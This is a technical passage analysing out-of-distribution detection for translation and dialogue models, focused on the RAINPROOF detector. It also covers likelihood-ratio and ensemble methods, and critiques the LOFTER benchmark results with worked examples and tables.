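The averaging comes from *InfoLM* (Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida, 2021), which measures how similar a generated text is to one written by a human. InfoLM hides each token in turn, uses a separate language model to predict it, and averages the predictions into a "bag of distributions". Averaging avoids comparing every position in one text with every position in the other, which would take too much computation for long texts. InfoLM gives rare tokens more weight in the average because they reveal more about a text's content. RAINPROOF weights every step equally, so common words and punctuation can dominate.

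Darrin and colleagues also average over steps to save space. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,200 stored vectors take 240 megabytes at 32 bits per number, while storing every step of 1,200 twelve-token translations would take 2.9 gigabytes. Even with averaging, scoring an input took about 90 milliseconds, compared with 2 milliseconds for the score that uses the uniform distribution.

The stored vectors represent normal inputs, but the model's answers to those inputs may be wrong. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) presents a related method for detecting translations that are detached from their source. The method compares the model's attention, which records how much the model draws on each source token, with either a uniform distribution or reference data. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT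 and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes that reference data as confirmed-correct translations. Limiting RAINPROOF's reference set to confirmed-correct translations might improve error detection, but it would also make ordinary inputs that the model translates badly look more like OOD inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and normally writes about weather and football. For one stored weather text, the model's distributions over (sun, rain, goal, team) were (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.05, 0.05). Their average is the first row of the table.

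| Stored text | sun | rain | goal | team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weather B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Football | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A new input produces (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and then (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), so the model favors "sun" followed by "goal". The average is (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). At α = 0.5, the divergence from Weather A is

−2 log(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.4 × 0.1) + √(0.05 × 0.4) + √(0.05 × 0.1)) = −2 log 0.859 = 0.303

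The divergence is 0.438 from Weather B and 0.359 from Football. The anomaly score is the smallest of the three divergences, 0.303. An ordinary weather text with the average (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) scores only 0.003.

The reference set determines what counts as normal. A new football text with the average (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45) also scores 0.003, but the new text's score would rise to 1.02 if the deployer removed the stored football text. Adding a stored text can only lower scores or leave them unchanged, so the threshold needs to be chosen again whenever the reference set grows. The texts used to choose the threshold must not be in the reference set, because a stored text is at distance zero from itself.

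### Why the convex guarantees don't apply

A finite collection of different vectors isn't convex, because it doesn't contain every mixture of its members. RAINPROOF's third step is therefore a nearest-neighbor search. The search always finds a smallest divergence, but several stored vectors may tie for it, and those vectors may differ greatly from one another.

Suppose a text has the average (0.275, 0.225, 0.225, 0.275), exactly halfway between Weather A and Football. Its divergence from each is 0.224, or 0.369 with KL, so a tiny change in the text could switch its nearest neighbor from one topic to the other. Given equal KL divergences, the Pythagorean inequality would require the divergence between Weather A and Football to be zero, but KL(Football‖Weather A) is 1.76.

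A detector could restore convexity by adding every mixture of the stored vectors to the set. The halfway text would then score zero, although no stored text resembles it. The gaps between stored texts help detect unfamiliar inputs, so it may be better to keep the gaps and lose the guarantees.

The link to Sanov's theorem is also weak, and Darrin and colleagues mention it only in a footnote. *Information Theory and Statistics* (Csiszár and Shields, 2004) states the theorem for sets that are essentially determined by their interior, and a finite set of points has no interior. The theorem assumes independent draws, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it.

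Even as an analogy, the theorem suggests an odd order for the divergence's arguments. RAINPROOF puts the stored vector first, as Csiszár does with members of Π. With KL, the score would then reflect how surprising the stored text's token frequencies would be if the new text's distribution had generated them. It would be more natural for a detector to measure how surprising the new text is given a stored one, which requires KL(p̄(x)‖s). Csiszár and Shields show that minimizing a divergence in this direction amounts to choosing the distribution under which the observed frequencies are most likely.

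The order of the arguments makes no difference at α = 0.5, and at very low α the score ranks inputs almost exactly as the more natural KL(p̄(x)‖s) would. Darrin and colleagues found that values of α near 0 worked best with a reference set, which they attribute to the tail of the distribution. The change of direction is another way to describe this effect, since at low α the score heavily penalizes tokens that are likely in the new text but very unlikely in the stored one.

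### What averaging discards

Averaging the output distributions discards the order of the steps. If the model is nearly certain of every token, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have almost the same average. When the model is less certain, the average can still reflect some of the word order, because each distribution depends on the tokens before it.

The average also doesn't show how uncertainty was spread over the text. The two outputs below have the same average, (0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), so they get the same reference score from RAINPROOF.

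| Output | First step | Second step | Mean KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp, one uncertain | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Two moderate | 0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.29 |

The score without reference examples does separate them, but it ignores which tokens are likely. The two scores therefore use partly different information, so a detector could reasonably combine them.

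Csiszár and Shields prove that the KL divergence between two averaged probability distributions is never larger than the average of the divergences between matching steps, so averaging can hide differences between texts but not create them. This holds for any f-divergence, provided the two texts have the same number of steps. Comparing step by step would keep more information, but Darrin and colleagues point out that it would require a separate reference set for each step and more computation.

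### Nearest text or average distance?

Taking the minimum suits normal data that falls into several clusters, because a new text only has to resemble one stored text. The appendix to *RAINPROOF* also tests a variant that averages the divergences from all the stored vectors. The table compares the two methods on the weather and football example, using α = 0.5.

| New text | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
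| Ordinary weather | 0.003 | 0.351 |
| Ordinary football | 0.003 | 0.687 |
| "Sun" then "goal" | 0.303 | 0.367 |
| Halfway between the topics | 0.224 | 0.236 |

The mean ranks the ordinary football text as the most anomalous, because two of the three stored texts are about weather. It ranks the halfway text as the most normal. A single Gaussian causes the same failure for Mahalanobis distance.

In the dialogue tests, where the normal data was customer-service conversations, the minimum usually worked much better than the mean. With Rényi divergence, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting everyday conversations from the DyDA dataset, while the mean had 0.60. On MELD, a set of conversations with several speakers, the minimum had 0.85 and the mean had 0.64.

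For closely related languages, however, the mean did better with Rényi divergence:

| Normal language → OOD language | Rényi, minimum | Rényi, mean | Fisher-Rao, minimum | Fisher-Rao, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish → Catalan | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Dutch → Afrikaans | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Spanish → Portuguese | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

One possible reason is that a Catalan sentence needs only one lookalike among the stored Spanish sentences to have a low minimum distance, while a single lookalike barely changes the mean distance. But the mean did worse with Fisher-Rao distance on all three pairs, so this can't be the whole explanation. Fisher-Rao distance has an upper limit, so a few very distant stored texts affect its mean less than they affect the Rényi mean.

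Darrin and colleagues plotted clusters in the encoder's internal features, not in the averaged output distributions. The dialogue results are consistent with clusters in the outputs too, but don't show them directly. Averaging the divergences from the five or ten nearest stored texts would be a compromise that still allows for clusters and reduces the influence of one stray example, such as a Catalan sentence mistakenly included in the Spanish reference set.

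### Does the nearest sentence explain the decision?

Darrin and colleagues suggest that a user can check a decision by looking at the stored sentence that produced the score. They give four Catalan inputs to the Spanish-to-English model. The last column gives each translation's BLEU score.

| Catalan input | Nearest stored Spanish sentence | Score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aquesta és una carta molt estranya" (This is a very strange letter) | "Este carro es chiquito" (This car is tiny) | 0.74 | 26.27 |
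| "Austràlia no és Àustria" (Australia isn't Austria) | "La vida no es fácil" (Life isn't easy) | 0.82 | 21.86 |
| "Aquesta cola s'ha esbravat i no té bon gust" (This cola is flat and tastes bad) | "Esta cuchara es de té" (This is a teaspoon) | 1.14 | 4.09 |
| "Ahir a la nit vàrem treballar fins a les deu" (We worked until ten last night) | "Dar gato por liebre" (To pass off a cat as a hare) | 1.23 | 3.75 |

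They conclude that the model handles an input better when it is close to the reference set and its nearest sentence has a similar meaning. The scores are consistent with the BLEU values in these four cases, but the paired sentences don't have similar meanings. For example, "Life isn't easy" has the same grammatical form as "Australia isn't Austria" but a different meaning. In the caption to the longer table in the appendix, they describe the similarity as grammatical, which fits better.

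The match for the cola sentence may be the most informative. The model translated the sentence as "This tail s'ha esbravat i no tea bon gust", treating the Catalan verb "té" ("has") as the Spanish noun for tea. The nearest stored sentence is about a teaspoon. RAINPROOF compares distributions over output tokens, so the match may come from "this" and "tea" in the two English outputs. Showing users the outputs as well as the Spanish inputs would make such a connection easier to see.

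The explanation is faithful in one respect, because the nearest stored vector determines the score. But the matched sentence alone doesn't determine the decision. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) tests whether inputs with the same nearest example also get the same prediction. If two inputs both match "La vida no es fácil", one at a distance of 0.1 and the other at 1.2, RAINPROOF might accept the first and flag the second. A user therefore also needs the distance and the threshold.

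Distances are hard to interpret, as *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, and a user who can't see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. Few people could say whether a distance score of 0.82 is close. It would help to compare the score with those of normal texts, for example by saying that 95% of them score lower.

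*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) proposes, as a minimal test for classifiers, that the most similar training example should belong to the class the model predicted. A picture of a dog, for example, would not justify the answer "cat". RAINPROOF can't meet an equivalent requirement when it flags an input as OOD, because every stored example is supposed to be normal. It can at most provide the closest normal text and the claim that the input is too different even from that.

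Listing the tokens that account for the difference would support that claim better. In the weather and football example, the average probability of "goal" was 0.4 for the new text and 0.05 for its nearest neighbor, Weather A. A user would learn more from "unusually high probability for 'goal'" than from seeing Weather A.

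## Can a second model serve as the reference?

RAINPROOF's reference set covers only the texts that a deployer has stored. A second language model can supply a reference for any text, because it can compute its own probabilities for the same tokens. Most methods of this kind score the input rather than the answer. A model that predicts the next token gives every existing text x a log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

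log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The obvious detector would need only one model and would flag texts with a low likelihood. It can fail badly.

### Why raw likelihood misleads

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on one dataset and tested it on another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood (base 2) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower values mean higher likelihood.

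| Training data | New images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model gave the OOD images a higher likelihood than new images of the kind it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way. The failure did not occur in reverse, when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images.

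Other researchers called this a paradox. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that basic probability explains it. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. Yet all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are so many sequences with about 90 heads. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore miss a two-headed coin. Short, simple or repetitive text can get a high likelihood for the same reason.

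### The likelihood ratio

A better detector also asks how likely the input would be if it were OOD. Suppose that a share π of inputs is OOD, and that p_in and p_out are the true distributions of the two kinds of input. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

π / (1 − π) · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The first factor is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by p_out(x) / p_in(x) ranks them by their probability of being OOD. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that no other score detects more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

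In practice, nobody knows p_out. A detector replaces it with a background model and p_in with a model of the normal data:

LLR(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_background(x)

The anomaly score is −LLR(x). Using raw likelihood alone amounts to assuming that p_out is uniform, so that OOD texts look like random strings of characters, but few real OOD texts do.

This score is closely related to KL divergence. Averaging it over texts drawn from the first model gives

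Σ_x p_model(x) · log(p_model(x) / p_background(x)) = KL(p_model‖p_background)

which is positive unless the two models are identical. Averaging it over texts drawn from the background model gives −KL(p_background‖p_model), which is negative. For a single text, the score uses only the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear, whereas RAINPROOF compares whole output distributions.

For example, suppose a model was trained on radiology reports and the background model on general English. The table gives invented probabilities for the four words in each of two texts.

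| Text | Model | Background |
|---|---|---|
| "Bilateral pleural effusions resolved" (IN) | 0.02, 0.3, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.0001, 0.05, 0.4, 0.005 |
| "See you next week" (OOD) | 0.01, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 |

The log-likelihood under the radiology model is −8.8 for the medical text and −7.4 for the farewell, so raw likelihood wrongly ranks the farewell as more normal. Under the background model, the values are −18.4 and −6.2. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore 9.6 for the medical text and −1.3 for the farewell, which correctly ranks the medical text as more normal.

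### A background model trained on corrupted data

The idea of comparing two distributions goes back at least to 1994, but Ren, Liu and colleagues adapted it to deep generative models in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They treat each input as a mixture of background, such as the black pixels around an object or the common words in a text, and semantic content specific to the normal data. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the semantic content affects the ratio. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a later score, applies a similar subtraction to internal features.

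The background model is a second copy of the network, trained on corrupted versions of the normal data. The corruption replaces a random share of the pixels or letters, usually 10–20%, which destroys specific patterns but keeps the overall statistics. The table gives AUROC for the three tests.

| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
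| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of 10 known classes of bacteria | DNA of 60 classes discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

In the clothing test, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and digits have a lot of black around them. In the DNA test, likelihood depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio reduced this dependence. On the DNA, it also did better than the average of 20 classifiers, which had an AUROC of 0.695. However, the ratio's false positive rate was still high, at 47% for an 80% true positive rate.

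Tuning the amount of corruption requires some idea of what OOD data looks like. Ren and colleagues tuned it on OOD data different from their final test data, and report that simulated OOD data can also work. Random corruption seems less suitable for language, because replacing words at random damages grammar as well as topic. A background model trained on such text would predict ordinary English worse than the main model does, so the background would no longer cancel.

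### A fine-tuned model and its base

A pretrained language model already predicts ordinary language well, so it can serve as the background model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with a main model, which is a copy fine-tuned on the normal texts. The detector flags a text if fine-tuning lowered its likelihood or raised it too little. It needs no class labels or OOD examples.

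Llama 2 and Mistral models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 datasets contain requests to digital assistants, and the out-of-distribution requests fall outside the normal categories.

| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
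|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD requests | Other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS requests | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 requests | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

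(The paper defines the likelihood baseline with the symbol it uses for the base model, although the fine-tuned model would be the more natural choice. Readers can't be sure which of the two produced these figures.)

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because length can inflate the ratio. Zhang and colleagues attribute the AUROC of 0.008 to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences and so have a lower total likelihood. But the ratio is also a sum over tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, regardless of topic. A 300-token post would get a ratio of 30 and a 20-token sentence would get 2, so the detector would separate them perfectly without having learned anything about newsgroups. Dividing by the number of tokens would give 0.1 for both.

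*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind for a different score, based on a model's internal activations. Its AUROC for detecting spam was 0.919, but fell to 0.530 when the spam and normal messages had similar lengths. A near-perfect AUROC on texts of very different lengths is therefore not evidence that a score detects differences in content. The assistant requests are a better test of the ratio because they are all short, and the ratio beat likelihood on all three of those datasets.

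In an earlier test, Jin and colleagues (2022) found that the ratio between a fine-tuned GPT-2 and its base did worse than their own method, which trains a model to separate groups of similar texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weaker result to GPT-2's small size, but their own results don't improve steadily with scale. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the results on assistant requests and lowered the AUROC for spam text messages from 0.866 to 0.810.

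Zhang and colleagues also tried the ratio on question-answering models. One was MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on math problems. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer. A detector should flag such a question as OOD, but the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.13 on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, with problems from the MATH dataset as the normal data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the questions being short. But if short questions simply carried too little information, the AUROC would be near 0.5, so something must have systematically reversed the ranking, possibly length again.

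Scoring the model's answer helped, but the best way to do so varied. The table gives AUROC for BoolQ questions.

| Text scored | MetaMath | Legal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Answer, given the question | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Answer on its own | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer scoring the answer on its own, saying that this consistently does best. With MATH as the normal data, however, scoring the answer given the question did better on all three OOD datasets. A deployer would need some OOD questions to learn which version suits a particular model.

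### What must the base model have seen?

The ratio works best when the base model predicts OOD texts well and predicts normal texts noticeably worse than the fine-tuned model does. Spam text messages don't meet the first condition because they often contain deliberate misspellings, which are unlikely under both models. The ratio cancels out this low likelihood, while raw likelihood keeps it as a sign that the text is OOD. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on spam, the ratio's AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000, but this required examples of spam in advance.

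The second condition fails if the base model already predicts the normal data well. For example, a base model trained on a company's public support forum may predict support questions almost as well as the fine-tuned copy does. The ratio for normal inputs then moves towards zero, where many OOD inputs also lie. If the two models were identical, every input would get the same score.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these methods for assuming that the base model covers all anomalies and calls them "computationally prohibitive". The first criticism fits the spam result, but whether the second holds depends on the set-up. With LoRA, the two models can share one copy of the main weights, and the LoRA matrices add only about 8 million numbers to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Scoring a text takes one pass with the matrices on and one with them off, without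 generating any text. Two separately stored models would need about twice the memory.

Access may be a bigger obstacle. The detector needs the probability of every token in the input under both models, even when a token is very unlikely. An operator that returns probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens at each step of an answer doesn't provide these input probabilities.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

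An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Each member can be compared with the average of the group. If M models give the next token the distributions p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄, their disagreement is

I = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m‖p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

This is the mutual information between the next token and the choice of model. It measures how much knowing which model made the prediction reduces uncertainty about the token. Each KL term is an average log-likelihood ratio, with the ensemble's average prediction as the background model.

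The average can be flat because the individual models are uncertain or because they disagree, and the right-hand side separates these two causes. H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, and the mean entropy of the individual models is the part that comes from each model's own uncertainty. Suppose there are two models and two possible tokens.

| First model | Second model | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
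|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

In the first row, both models assign the tokens equal probability, as they might with two synonyms. In the second, each model is confident in a different token, which is more suspicious. The entropy of the averaged distribution doesn't distinguish the two cases.

High divergence between ensemble members suggests an unfamiliar input, because the members learned from the same data and should agree on familiar inputs. It has the opposite meaning with a fine-tuned model and its base. Those two models learned from different data, so a text that is much more likely under the fine-tuned one is in-distribution.

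*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) tested this with an ensemble of ten English-to-German translation models. It also introduced reverse mutual information, which averages KL(p̄‖p_m) instead. This measure becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the ensemble average. It is also easier to estimate, because it uses samples from the ensemble as a whole instead of from each member. The table gives AUROC, with English news as the normal input.

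| OOD input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| English with shuffled words | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Total uncertainty did worse than chance on French and German because the ensemble often copied the foreign words into its output with high confidence. The ensemble's members still disagreed more than they did on English, so mutual information detected many of these inputs. Another estimate of reverse mutual information, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the candidate translations, reached 0.80 for French and 0.89 for German.

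Disagreement isn't better than total uncertainty on every task. The two gave similar results for speech recognition, and total uncertainty was better at finding bad translations of ordinary English news, where a sentence may be hard for every model in the same way.

An ensemble doesn't automatically fix raw likelihood either. In their clothing-and-digits test, Ren and colleagues tried a score that averages the log-likelihoods of five models and subtracts their variance. Its AUROC was 0.221, better than a single model's 0.089 but still far below chance. All five models were trained on the same images, so they could share a preference for black pixels. A background model trained on different data can correct such a preference, but disagreement within an ensemble only reveals mistakes that its members don't share.

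Ensembles also require repeated inference and several stored sets of weights, as Vashurin and colleagues note. Ten translation models take about ten times the computation of one, both in training and in use. Some of this computation also improves the output. Malinin and Gales's ensemble had a BLEU score of 30.1 on English-to-German news, compared with 28.8 for a single model. For large language models, an option that takes less computation is to keep a single text generator and build the ensemble from separate classifiers that check its conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this with models that label conversations as safe or unsafe, on the reasoning that they should disagree more about unfamiliar ones.

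## How well are shifts detected in translation and dialogue?

Darrin and colleagues presented RAINPROOF at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in December 2023. They tested it on their own benchmark, LOFTER, because earlier work on OOD text had concentrated on English and on classification. A version of RAINPROOF had the best average AUROC in every part of LOFTER. But those averages combine near-perfect results with weak ones, and part of the lead depends on settings that seem to have been chosen using results on the OOD data.

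### The LOFTER benchmark

The translation models are small open models from the Helsinki-NLP project, and each translates one language into English. The chatbot is DialoGPT, fine-tuned on MultiWOZ, a collection of customer-service conversations in which a person played the automated assistant.

| Shift | Model | Normal inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | German to English | Tatoeba sentences | Dutch sentences, French news |
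| Language | Spanish to English | Tatoeba sentences | Catalan and Portuguese sentences, French news |
| Language | Dutch to English | Tatoeba sentences | Afrikaans sentences |
| Domain | Spanish and German to English | Tatoeba sentences or news | Parliamentary proceedings, medical texts |
| Dialogue | DialoGPT | MultiWOZ conversations | Everyday conversations, phone calls, meetings, acted scenes |

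Most of the test sets contain 3,000 texts, but the Catalan set has 1,630 and the Afrikaans set 1,373. The French tests use news articles, which differ from Tatoeba's short sentences in style as well as language, so a detector could do well on them without recognizing French.

The next table gives the average AUROC for each kind of shift, with FPR95 in brackets. FPR95 here is the share of normal texts that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD texts.

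| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, no reference | 0.95 (25%) | 0.85 (62%) | 0.79 (64%) |
| Fisher-Rao, no reference | 0.93 (28%) | 0.81 (67%) | 0.76 (68%) |
| Energy | 0.89 (44%) | 0.79 (78%) | 0.65 (76%) |
| MSP | 0.87 (44%) | 0.79 (77%) | 0.66 (72%) |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.78 (79%) | 0.73 (88%) | 0.65 (95%) |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 (57%) | 0.73 (88%) | – |
| Rényi projection | 0.88 (34%) | 0.86 (50%) | 0.86 (52%) |
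| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.88 (35%) | 0.81 (69%) | 0.76 (75%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 (26%) | 0.78 (59%) | 0.84 (55%) |

The no-reference score detects language shifts best, while the projection, which uses a reference set, is best for domain and dialogue shifts. This makes sense if an unfamiliar language disrupts the model's confidence at many steps, while an unfamiliar topic mainly changes which words it predicts. Even the best scores have high false-alarm rates on domain and dialogue shifts. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar conversations with the Rényi projection would mean rejecting about half of the normal ones.

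### Distant and closely related languages

The 0.95 average for language shifts combines three almost perfect results with three weaker ones. The last column below gives FPR95 for the no-reference Rényi score.

| Normal → OOD | Rényi, no reference | Energy | Rényi projection | Mahalanobis | FPR95, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German → Dutch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1% |
| German → French | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1% |
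| Spanish → French | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Spanish → Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 27% |
| Spanish → Catalan | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Dutch → Afrikaans | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 67% |

On the first three pairs, energy already works so well that RAINPROOF can improve on it only slightly. RAINPROOF helps most on Portuguese and Catalan, where its no-reference score beats energy by at least 0.14. On Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch, the lead shrinks to 0.03, and catching 95% of the Afrikaans sentences would mean rejecting two thirds of the Dutch ones.

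The Mahalanobis column in the detailed results doesn't match the summary. Its six values average 0.81, but the summary gives 0.92, and the corresponding FPR95 values average about 52%, compared with 26% in the summary. COMET-QE also differs, averaging 0.61 in the detailed results and 0.71 in the summary. RAINPROOF's own averages match closely. If the detailed figures are right, Mahalanobis distance falls from third place to below energy, MSP and both projections.

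In a separate comparison on closely related languages, Darrin and colleagues tested two more detectors that use internal features. Maximum cosine similarity compares a text's features with those of the most similar reference text, and data depth measures how central the features are among the reference texts. These detectors had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.57, respectively, compared with 0.85 for the no-reference score. Likelihood had a slightly lower AUROC than the no-reference score (0.81) but a better FPR95 (55% versus 66%), so the choice between those two would depend on how many OOD inputs a deployer needs to catch.

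### Domain shifts

The detailed results for the four domain tests are less favorable than the summary. The no-reference score has an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.89 and an FPR95 of 70% to 82%. Those FPR95 values cannot average 62%, the figure given in the summary.

The German medical texts reveal a more serious inconsistency. In the detection results, the no-reference score has an AUROC of 0.86 on them. In a separate experiment, Darrin and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejected 20% of normal German texts, and it then rejected only 7% of the medical ones. Random rejection would have caught more. With those rates, the AUROC can't exceed

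0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.81

even if the detector ranked all the remaining texts perfectly. The two experiments must therefore have used different settings or flagged opposite ends of the scale. The second explanation is plausible, because the model translated these medical texts well and may have been more confident about them than about its normal inputs. A deployer who has to fix the settings and the direction in advance shouldn't expect an AUROC of 0.86.

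Methods that use a reference set detected the same medical texts better. The Rényi projection and maximum cosine similarity both had an AUROC of 0.90. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.89 and an FPR95 of 39%, and it rejected 81% of the medical texts in the threshold experiment.

### Dialogue shifts

In dialogue, no method did best on every dataset. Maximum cosine similarity is missing from the summary, but it had the highest AUROC on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

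| OOD conversations | Rényi, no reference | Rényi projection | Mahalanobis | Maximum cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DyDA | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| MELD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Maximum cosine similarity reached 0.94 on another dialogue set, compared with 0.87 for the projection. Its average over all eight dialogue tests was about 0.83, close to the 0.84 in the summary for Mahalanobis distance. Including it would not have changed the overall winner, but it would have shown that RAINPROOF's lead depends on which conversations are tested. Cosine similarity also needs internal activations, which RAINPROOF doesn't.

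DyDA and DailyDialog are versions of the same corpus, yet the projection's AUROC is 0.91 on one and 0.72 on the other. Since the topics are the same, the difference may come from how each version divides and formats the conversations. A chatbot's detector could respond to such details as much as to the topic, so its normal examples should have the same format as the inputs it will receive.

The average also counts the MELD and DyDA conversations twice, with almost identical results each time, and the projection does well on both. Two methods with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms. On DyDA, the projection and Mahalanobis distance both had an AUROC of 0.91, but FPR95 was 42% for the projection and 21% for Mahalanobis distance.

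### Larger and multilingual models

Darrin and colleagues then tried three larger models. The first was BLOOMZ, an instruction-following version of BLOOM, an open multilingual language model whose developers did not specifically train it on German. They had BLOOMZ translate Tatoeba sentences into English, with German as the OOD language and languages BLOOM had learned as the normal ones. The second was Facebook's entry in a 2019 translation competition, which they tested with Russian and German. The third was NLLB (No Language Left Behind), a translation model designed to cover as many languages as possible.

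| Score | BLOOMZ | Facebook | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, no reference | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| MSP | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Rényi projection | 0.71 | 0.74 | – |
| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On BLOOMZ, the no-reference score is barely better than chance and slightly worse than MSP. The projection is clearly better, but its FPR95 is still about 80%. One possible reason is that the normal inputs cover several languages, and the model's confidence probably varies between them. The normal scores would then span a much wider range than in a test with a single normal language, making German harder to distinguish. BLOOMZ may also have learned some German from text that its developers didn't label as German.

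NLLB covers so many languages that Darrin and colleagues had trouble finding one that was OOD. The model requires a special token that identifies the input language, so they instead gave it texts in a language that didn't match the token. Likelihood detected these mismatches best, and the no-reference score almost failed. Their explanation is that the inputs weren't really OOD, because NLLB covered the languages and was still well calibrated on them.

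The explanation is reasonable for the texts, but less so for the complete input, which includes the language token. If NLLB rarely saw a French text with a Spanish token in training, that combination is OOD by the usual definition. An operator would also want to detect it, because users often select the wrong language. At best, the explanation suggests that likelihood might work when the model can interpret the text but the requested task is inconsistent with it.

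The no-reference Fisher-Rao score had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 and an FPR95 of 100% on NLLB. A detector that gave every input the same score would produce these figures, so the cause may be a numerical problem rather than a lack of information in the outputs. The main results for BLOOMZ give the same two figures, but the appendix gives 0.57 and 93%.

### Were the settings chosen with OOD data in view?

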